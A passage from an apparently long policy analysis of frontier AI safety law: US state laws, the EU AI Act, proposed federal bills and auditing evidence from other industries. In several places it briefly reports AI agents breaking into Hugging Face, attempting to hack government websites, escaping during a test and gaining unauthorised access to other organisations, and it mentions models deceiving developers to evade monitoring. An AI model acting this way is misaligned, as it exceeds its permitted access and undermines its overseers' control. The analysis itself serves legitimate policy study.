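Both figures are fairly easy to check, but they leave gaps. A model trained with computing power just below the threshold is not a frontier model under any of the three laws, however capable it is. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but few customers could train a model above the computing threshold without having to publish a safety framework. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, so the state may close some of these gaps.

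The state laws also share a definition of "catastrophic risk". It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The definition covers only cases where the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

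This definition includes much smaller disasters than OpenAI's framework, which covers those with thousands of casualties. A prosecutor could argue that the framework is therefore incomplete, but the company could reasonably respond that the laws do not prescribe any particular capability threshold.

The states' definition excludes harm from information that is publicly available outside AI models. A company can therefore disregard harm from what its model repeats from textbooks, but it cannot argue that its model poses no catastrophic risk merely because a rival's model gives out the same information. It may still cite the rival as a reason to relax its safeguards if its own framework allows that.

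None of the three laws forbids a company from releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk. The definition only determines what the company must assess, describe and report.

### What a company must do under the state laws

Each state requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework", much like the safety frameworks most of them already had. The company must describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it applies safeguards, and how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The legislators chose the topics and left the content to the companies. New York's requirement is slightly stricter than California's because companies must describe their practices "in detail".

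When a company releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can publish them on the day of release, so nobody outside the company has to see the evidence beforehand. OpenAI gave the public two days' notice with GPT-6 Astra, more than these laws require.

Companies must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. In California, these go to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless the company specifies another reasonable schedule. In New York, they go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which must agree to any schedule other than every three months. The state agencies keep the summaries confidential. None of the three laws gives an agency the power to test a model itself.

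*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to enforce its law. The objection is largely right, because an agency that reads only a company's own summary will rarely discover that the company left something out.

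Incident reports could help, but the laws define reportable incidents narrowly. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Losing control of a model counts only if somebody is killed or injured, and no injuries are known from the summer's break-in at Hugging Face. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if it happens outside a test meant to elicit that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether an agent that escaped during a cybersecurity test meets those conditions.

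Unlike the other two states, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law, although the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The company must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

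The auditor judges whether the company has substantially complied with the law, including its own framework. An auditor who thought the company's danger threshold was far too high would have no violation to report if the company had applied it faithfully. The audit is annual, so it may come many months after a release.

New York and Illinois forbid large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement contains only names, addresses, major owners and contact details. A company that fails to file one owes $1,000 a day. The state cannot reject a statement on the grounds that the model is dangerous.

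### How a published threshold becomes enforceable

Before these laws, a safety framework was mostly a voluntary promise. California now requires each large developer to publish a framework and comply with it. If a company breaks its own framework, the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty. This makes the companies' thresholds binding without the state having to set any itself.

Suppose OpenAI classified a model as Critical and released it without the separate report on safeguards that its framework requires. The attorney general would have to prove only that OpenAI had skipped a promised step, not that the model was dangerous, so a court could decide the case without testing the model.

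It would be much harder to prove that the safeguards were too weak, because OpenAI's framework leaves that judgment to the company's leadership. A court could establish whether the leaders had made the judgment, but making it badly would not obviously violate the framework.

This gives companies a reason to write vaguely. A prosecutor can more easily enforce a precise promise, such as pausing whenever a model reaches a certain test score, than a promise to take "appropriate" measures. New York's requirement for detail may reduce the vagueness a little. But a company's lawyers will probably advise it to keep as much discretion as possible, and the most careful company could face the greatest legal risk because it promised the most.

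All three states also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, whose public version was worded more confidently than the private one, suggests how hard such a case could be to win. A prosecutor who considered the public version misleading would have to show that the difference was material, and then overcome Anthropic's argument that it honestly believed its research had sped up less than twofold.

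Prosecutors will often need an insider to tell them about a violation. California protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The protection does not cover reports to outside evaluators, so an employee in the position of Tomek Korbak, who says OpenAI dismissed him over his communications with METR, could not rely on it for those conversations alone. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

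Only a state's attorney general can seek the civil penalties. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their laws, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, while California lets employees sue over retaliation. If an attorney general lacks the staff or political will to bring a case, nobody else can enforce the framework under these laws.

The penalties are also small. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. A prosecutor might find several violations in one release, and a finding that a company broke its safety promises would hurt its reputation. But the fine would have little influence on any executive deciding whether to delay an important model.

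### Rewriting the framework

A company can change a threshold it finds inconvenient. In all three states, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It does not need anyone's approval, and the justification does not have to meet any standard. The attorney general can enforce the old rule only against what the company did while that rule applied.

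A further weakness is that the 30-day period, read literally, lets a company amend its framework, release a model under the new version and publish the change several weeks later. The Astra determination took less than 30 days. A court might decide that a company has to follow the published version, but the laws do not make this clear.

Anthropic rewrote its policy less than two months after California's law took effect, replacing the research threshold it had just applied to Claude Opus 4.6. It published the new version with a long explanation, so it appears to have complied with the law. If it had found in March that Opus 4.6 could do a junior researcher's job, its old promise to make an "affirmative case" would no longer have applied.

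Companies need some freedom to rewrite their thresholds, because tests go out of date and a fixed threshold may end up measuring the wrong thing. The current laws make it somewhat embarrassing to lower a standard but do not prevent it. Legislators could have allowed rewrites while delaying any change that weakens a safeguard, for instance by requiring companies to publish it 60 days before it takes effect.

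### What legislators removed

California and New York both considered giving prosecutors a standard that companies could not rewrite. A spring draft of the California Legislature's *SB1047* (2024) would have created a Frontier Model Division to review developers' annual certifications and publish summaries of its findings. Legislators dropped the division before passing the bill that August, but kept a ban on releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling mass casualties or comparable harm. The attorney general could have asked a court to enforce the ban.

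Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, arguing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. This is a fair criticism of the bill's coverage, but not an argument against its ban. The law Newsom signed a year later also covers only the largest models.

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. SB 53 followed those recommendations. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* called it the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047, and legislators weakened it further before it passed. An earlier version required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but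 the final law doesn't require them. Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made companies' assessments of internal use confidential, according to a California Legislature analysis.

New York's ban got further, becoming law before it was repealed. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after negotiating amendments with lawmakers, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments repealed the original article and replaced much of it with California's text. The original was due to take effect 90 days after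 it became law, so on paper the ban may have been in force for about a week.

The amendments also reduced the maximum fines by nine-tenths, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation would originally have cost up to $10 million, and each later one up to $30 million. Earlier drafts had also included outside audits and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

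The ban would have changed who decides. A company that followed its framework perfectly could still have lost in court if a judge found the remaining risk unreasonable. Under the present laws, a company that sets a dangerously high threshold is safe from prosecution as long as it follows that threshold.

Opponents reasonably worried that "unreasonable risk" was too vague for a company to know in advance whether a judge would agree with its assessment of a new kind of model. Judges would also decide with hindsight, and few of them know how to interpret a test of hacking ability. But courts already apply standards of reasonable care to medicines, aircraft and chemical plants with the help of expert witnesses. A company could also have reduced its uncertainty by asking outside evaluators to examine the model before release, and the ban would have usefully encouraged this.

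Illinois, which acted last, restored the audits but not the ban. Companies influenced the details there as well. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that lawmakers responded to concerns from Anthropic and others with amendments on auditors' qualifications, audit content and the protection of confidential information. Lawmakers also postponed the start date from 2027 to 2028.

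### Florida's request to a court

The state AI laws leave older law in place, including negligence law, and Florida is trying to use that older law to get a stronger remedy than any of the AI laws provides. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 28 September 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court in Highlands County to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

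The motion is part of a lawsuit that Uthmeier filed on 1 June against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence* lists gross negligence, public nuisance and strict liability among the suit's ten counts. The case arose mainly from other harms. According to a statement by the Florida Attorney General, the state had opened a criminal investigation after prosecutors read conversations between ChatGPT and the gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. In the September motion, Uthmeier also asks the court to keep minors off ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting its safety.

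To support the request about new models, Uthmeier cites the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, including the break-in at Hugging Face and attempts to hack US government websites. Walker and Lotz (2026) report in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* that he argues the company cannot properly regulate its own technology. He also cites Altman's public support for slowing down, describing the order as one that "the Defendants themselves have publicly endorsed". That is clever, but supporting an industry-wide slowdown is different from agreeing to stop alone while rivals continue.

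A judge has a clear advantage over the state agencies because a court can order a company to stop and punish it if it disobeys. Both sides can also present evidence and appeal, which Anthropic had little chance to do before it lost Fable. But the judge would have to decide what makes a guardrail independent, who should check it and when it is good enough, and Florida has no AI safety statute that covers those questions. One county court would in effect set a danger threshold for a company with users all over the world.

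Temporary injunctions are also meant to prevent harm while a case continues, so the court would have to act before it had heard the full evidence. That makes them better suited to emergencies than to setting lasting rules about which models a company may build.

### The EU's coverage rule

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These are models at least as capable as the most advanced ones, which could therefore do large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in the state laws.

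The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. It can argue at the same time that its model, exceptionally, does not pose a systemic risk despite the computing power used. The Commission decides whether to accept the argument, and if it refuses, the strict duties apply.

The Commission can also designate a model that is below the numerical threshold, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. It considers factors such as the model's test results, autonomy and number of users. This covers efficient models that a purely numerical rule would miss. After six months, the developer can ask the Commission to reconsider the designation.

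The presumption, the right to contest it and the designation all concern whether the law covers a model. The Commission can designate a model without finding that it can help build a weapon, and a model can stay on the list for years without crossing any company's capability threshold. The panel can also alert the Commission when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk in the EU, a power that bears more directly on danger. The panel cannot order anything itself, but its alert can give the Commission a reason to act.

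### Company criteria under public supervision

The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. It does not specify how much risk is acceptable. Companies can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission approved in 2025. The Code leaves much of the decision about acceptable risk to the companies.

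A company that signs the code's safety chapter has to define tiers of dangerous capability and state which risks it will accept and why. It must consider at least four dangers: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If the risk is unacceptable by the company's own criteria, the company may not go ahead until it has reduced that risk. It sends its framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and normally submits a report on each model before putting it on the market.

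Under the EU's AI Act, as in California, the company sets the threshold and applies it. But the Commission can demand changes if it thinks the company's criteria are too lax to meet the Act's duty to reduce systemic risk, whereas California's attorney general can only hold the company to the framework it wrote. A company that rewrites its framework in Europe therefore has to satisfy a regulator, not just publish a justification.

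Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in another way that it complies.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce its view when it disagrees with a company. It can demand documents and, if they are insufficient, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, which may include access to the source code. If the evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern, the Commission can require stronger safeguards. It can also require the company to restrict the model's sale in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year. If a company earned Anthropic's third-quarter revenue in every quarter, the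 maximum fine would be about $2 billion, or 2,000 times California's maximum for one violation.

A company can still release a model without waiting for the Commission to approve its report, so these powers do not amount to a licensing system. The Commission will therefore usually have to act against a product that people are already using. It also controls only the European market, so a company that disagreed with a restriction could keep selling the model elsewhere, where attackers could still use it.

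### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first test concerns the summer's break-in at Hugging Face and an incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. In October the AI Office decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

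Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, citing a Bloomberg story of 4 December, that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission wants to know whether the break-ins affected organisations based in the EU. Almost five months after OpenAI disclosed its incident, the Commission has not decided whether to open a case and says officially only that it is "currently assessing the replies". That is slow compared with a release decision, though a regulator using new powers for the first time has good reason to prepare carefully.

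The AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Both incidents happened during testing, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers quoted in October doubted the Act covers them. Stanciuc's account suggests the Commission might reply that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

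If the lawyers are right, the Commission could order a released model off the European market but might be unable to act on a more capable one still in testing. The American state laws, by contrast, expressly require companies to assess the risks of using models internally, but they give no official the power to make a company stop.

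## Proposals for a binding decision outside the company

No US law gives anyone outside an AI company the job of deciding whether its new model is safe enough to release. Some proposals from 2025 and 2026 would let government officials refuse a release. Others would rely on independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that a government licenses to judge developers. The mildest would require outside evaluation but let the company release the model whatever the evaluator finds.

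### A government gate

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed regulation of frontier models based on that of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that certifies aircraft. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the models to aircraft, cars and medicines, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed. Under the proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model or reverse its release.

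The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects, but officials would hold the veto in both cases. Amodei wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but does not specify what form this would take, how long officials would have to decide, or where a company could appeal.

Amodei's essay also leaves open whether a company would have to wait for a decision before releasing a model. An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified it, so delays in certification keep the aircraft out of service. Amodei's comparison suggests the same rule for AI, but the essay asks only for a power to block releases, which could also mean that companies may release models unless officials object.

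By November, Amodei was outlining a law based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Under the proposal, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to build the next one. Unusually, this wait would apply even if nobody had found the model dangerous, so it would not depend on a disputed safety verdict.

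Senator Mark Warner's bill would provide access to a model 45 days before release, compared with 30 days in the June executive order. Forty-five days would have been long enough for one of METR's two reviews of Claude Opus 4.6, but not for the other. Early access can block a release only if someone has the authority to refuse it.

Other senators negotiating a bill want to let the government block unsafe models and to impose a duty of care on AI companies, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A duty of care generally requires reasonable precautions against harm, so a company could be at fault even if it had followed its own safety framework. California and New York both gave up a similar standard.

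### Anthropic's leaked draft bill

In October *Politico* obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Anthropic confirmed the draft was genuine and said it contained the policies the company had advocated since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). But the bill would give officials much less power than Amodei's essay suggested.

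Anthropic's proposed bill would let the US government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department.

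Commerce could not then block the model on its own. It would have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the judge would not have to consider the harm from leaving the model available. This is a strange omission from a safety bill, although proof of an imminent catastrophe would cover some of that harm.

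The word "imminent" could cause more trouble, because someone who gets a model's help with a biological weapon may need months to make it. A court could therefore find, on the day of release, that the danger is serious but not imminent.

Anthropic's preference for a judge is understandable. In June it lost its best product within hours, on evidence it had not seen in writing. A judge is also harder for a president or a rival company to influence than a commerce secretary. But a judge who owes no deference to technical experts would have to settle questions that divide those experts, such as whether a network counts as hardened.

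Hashim says the draft has good provisions on company security, containment failures and automated research. Safety advocates still criticized it, and Anthropic promised changes within days, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

### Licensed private verifiers

In April 2025 the policy analyst Dean Ball argued for a mixed public and private system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The government would authorise and oversee private bodies, which would certify developers that chose to take part. In return, a certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models.

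The argument for such bodies over a central regulator is that they can pay market salaries, change their tests without waiting for new rules, and compete to find better methods. They would also prevent any single official from holding up the whole industry. The weakness is that protection from lawsuits gives companies less reason to be careful, so the arrangement is good for the public only if the certificate is hard to earn.

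California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have written a similar bargain into law. The original version would have had the attorney general designate private certifiers and let developers use their certificates as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The bill stalled in the state senate.

A version of the idea without the protection for developers reached Congress on 4 June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, CAISI would license the verifiers, and every frontier developer with revenue above $500 million would have to hire one. The verifier would check whether the company followed its safety framework and whether the framework was good enough, while an Illinois auditor will check only whether the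 company followed it.

In July the sponsors introduced a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft, as Baeza Garcia reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, rather than CAISI, would license the verifiers. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and submit their methods for approval.

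Verifiers would judge whether a company achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Unlike the capability thresholds in companies' frameworks, this standard could let a very useful model pass with a level of risk that would disqualify a less useful one. Read literally, the standard also lets a company skip an easy safeguard if the benefits already outweigh the risk without it. Verifiers would have to predict a model's benefits, which existing evaluators have little practice doing.

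A company would need a verifier only if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. The verifier could see unredacted records and question staff, and would report at least every six months. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company could not get the wording softened first. The company would then have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier would have another week to judge whether it was adequate.

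A favourable report would not license the developer to release a model or protect it from lawsuits. Nor would an unfavourable report stop a release, although the Under Secretary could write rules making some corrections compulsory. The company would have to publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days, so much of the pressure on it would come from embarrassment, as it does now with METR's reviews.

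### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The bill gives the commerce secretary the power to stop a model. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary could also act without a referral. An order could cover development and internal use as well as release, so it could apply to a model still in testing. The EU may be unable to stop a model at that stage.

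The secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger was too urgent. The company could request a hearing within 10 days of receiving the order, and the secretary would have 30 days to hold the hearing and decide. The secretary would have to hand over the information behind the order and prove that the evidence was adequate.

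A final order would require a written finding and would last 90 days, renewable only with a new finding based on current facts. The company could then challenge it in federal court. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and deliberate violations could lead to ten years in prison.

Under these rules, Anthropic would have received written reasons in June and could have seen the evidence against Claude Fable 5. But it might not have got the model back any sooner. The export controls lasted 18 days, whereas a provisional order could last 45, and a court could hear only constitutional objections before a final order. The company's best chance would have been to ask the secretary to withdraw the order, and the secretary would have had to answer within 14 days.

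The bill would also forbid the president and federal agencies from using any other power to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might get around this by citing a different reason, such as suspected Chinese access to Mythos.

### Evaluation without a veto

Trahan's summary of the Great American draft includes no emergency power. A verifier could refer violations to prosecutors, but nobody could order a model off the market simply because it was too dangerous. The FRONTIER Act has a middle tier for companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The only outside evaluation it requires of them is a yearly audit of whether they have followed their own frameworks. The auditor would have no veto, although the commerce secretary could still issue an emergency order against their models.

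The argument for withholding a veto is that the science of evaluation is immature. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is "notoriously difficult" to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Officials who relied on poor tests could block harmless models and clear dangerous ones. Under compulsory evaluation alone, assessors could gain experience and build a public record before anyone gave them more power. But companies already use the same poor tests to decide whether to release their models, and they have a financial stake in the outcome.

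| | Amodei's June proposal | Anthropic's leaked draft | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a dangerous model? | The government, after outside tests | A federal court, at Commerce's request | Nobody, on grounds of danger alone | The commerce secretary |
| On what standard? | Unacceptable risk in four areas | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | – | Present or impending risk of harm on that scale |
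| How long does a decision take or last? | Not specified | Evaluators report imminent risks within 72 hours | – | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 for a final one, renewable |
| What appeal is there? | Not specified | A court makes the original decision | – | Hearing before the secretary, then federal court |
| What if nobody acts? | Unclear | The model ships | The model ships | The model ships |

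### When the deadline passes

A deadline means little until the law specifies whether the model ships or waits if the reviewer misses it.

Suppose an agency has 45 days for each review and finishes 80 out of 100 on time, and that 2% of models are dangerous. If the 20 unfinished cases are typical, they contain 0.4 dangerous models on average and 19.6 harmless ones. Holding all 20 until their reviews are finished would delay 49 harmless models for each dangerous one. That is worthwhile if a mistaken clearance does more than 49 times as much damage as a mistaken hold. That could easily be true if the delay is a few weeks and the danger is thousands of deaths, but the case for waiting weakens as the delay grows. Unfinished reviews probably contain more than their share of dangerous models, though, because worrying results take longer to investigate.

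The default outcome when an agency misses its deadline also affects how the company and the agency behave. If the model can ship automatically on day 45, the company has a reason to wait until day 40 to hand over its records. If the agency can hold the model indefinitely, it has little reason to hurry, since mistaken holds are hard to detect. Legislators could start the review period only when the company's file is complete, and allow one extension if the agency gives written reasons. If the agency still hadn't decided, the model could be released to a limited group of vetted users, as Mythos and GPT-5.6 were.

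The FRONTIER Act favours release at each stage. No company has to wait for approval, and a provisional order lapses after 45 days even if nobody has shown that the model is safe. The time limit is sensible for an emergency power, because officials could otherwise leave a poorly supported order in place for months. But favouring release means that the secretary has to notice the danger and act on it, usually after the model is already in use.

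The rule on hiring verifiers also has a default. The largest developers would have up to a year to hire one from when the Under Secretary first licensed an organisation able to do the work. If the Under Secretary never licensed one, the duty would never begin.

### Slow agencies and political favouritism

Critics expect a government gate to be slow because agencies cannot hire enough experts. The Great American draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, ten times its current budget, and let it pay technical experts above the normal civil service scale. Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The FRONTIER Act sets no budget for the Under Secretary's office, which would have 180 days to write three sets of rules. Verifiers would do much of the work, but the office would need its own experts to judge the verifiers' quality.

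Concerns about favouritism are harder to answer after the events of June 2026. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, could stop a model without the Under Secretary's agreement, and would choose the officer who hears the company's objections. The department that switched off Fable would therefore control nearly every step until the case reached court.

The sponsors propose disclosure and judicial review as safeguards. Congress would receive each order within three days, and the public would see a redacted version of each final order. A court could overturn a final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but under that standard judges usually defer to an agency's technical judgment. Anthropic's draft removes all of that deference. A better compromise would be a short emergency order followed by a court hearing within two or three weeks. The court would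 give some deference to technical findings but none to an official's unexplained suspicion.

### Lenient verifiers

Anthropic's draft would make it easy for companies to shop for lenient verifiers, because evaluators could certify themselves, without a licence or any government standard for their work. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, predicting that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

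The FRONTIER Act's main defence is the threat that a verifier will lose its licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if models the verifier had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The verifier could keep it by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company failed to carry out. This would give verifiers a good reason to put problems in writing. Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, argues that competition will improve verifiers' methods while the threat of revocation keeps them honest.

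Revocation works only if someone discovers the failure, though, and with catastrophic risks that may be too late. The bill also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is probably necessary, since no small organisation could insure itself against billions of dollars in damage. But it means that a careless verifier risks losing little except its licence. Verifiers would have less reason to be lenient if the Under Secretary assigned them to companies, but the bill does not provide for this.

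### Companies shaping their own rules

The largest developers are helping to shape these laws. Anthropic wrote its own bill, and OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Their support is weak evidence of a bill's quality, because they may want sensible rules but may also want rules that smaller rivals cannot afford.

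The FRONTIER Act addresses part of this objection by putting its most expensive duties on the richest companies. This leaves a gap in coverage like the one in the state laws, because a start-up with little revenue would not need a verifier, however dangerous its model. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but could not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

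### Overriding state laws

All these federal drafts would preempt, or override, some state AI laws. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains supporters' argument that a single national standard is better for innovation than a growing patchwork of state laws. Opponents fear that Congress will replace the country's only frontier AI laws with something weaker. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports one safety group's complaint that the Great American draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

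That draft would have overridden state laws aimed at AI development for three years. The FRONTIER Act covers fewer subjects (transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports), but its preemption has no expiry date. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws the bill is meant to preempt.

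As written, the FRONTIER Act is stronger than the laws it would replace. Its fines of up to $1 million per violation accrue daily, state attorneys general could help enforce it, and companies could not rewrite the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which the Under Secretary would set. But if a future Under Secretary set very low requirements, states could not impose stricter ones.

Anthropic's draft carries a greater risk because the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Because the draft would also override state laws, only Congress could tighten the rules. State courts could no longer suspend a model over catastrophic risk, which could defeat Florida's request for an order against OpenAI. The FRONTIER Act leaves general state laws alone, so Florida's negligence claim would probably survive. Anthropic's head of federal affairs,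 Anthony Cimino, has conceded that the company's preemption language was "not precise enough".

### Where the bills stand

None of these proposals is law. The FRONTIER Act has six sponsors, three from each party, and the House referred it to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). No committee vote has been reported since. Its larger predecessor, the Great American AI Act, was a discussion draft. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* noted in June that many observers expected it to fail in committee or on the House floor. Senators were still negotiating their own draft in mid-September, and Anthropic has not yet published the revision it promised in October.

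The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then, including Warner's, will lapse, and a member would have to reintroduce it for the next Congress to consider it.

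## What other industries show about who should certify safety

Governments have too little experience with frontier AI to know which arrangement for judging models works best. Other industries have used similar arrangements for decades, and researchers and investigators have studied four of them: outside auditors, company employees acting for a regulator, regulators reviewing drugs to a deadline, and risk officers inside banks. The quality of the evidence varies a lot. The study of auditors was a randomised experiment, the studies of drug reviews and banks were observational, and the evidence on company employees comes mainly from one disaster.

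### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory normally chooses and pays its auditor, much as AI companies do. The state can disqualify an auditor who files false reports, and it can close a factory or cut off its electricity. But before researchers ran an experiment on the system, regulators, auditors and factories all told them that the audits were unreliable.

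Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. About half kept the normal system. For the rest, the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central fund. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors were paid more if their readings were closer to the repeats. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

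Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the normal system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant. The repeat readings showed that 59% did.

| | Normal system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings that auditors put just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
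| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
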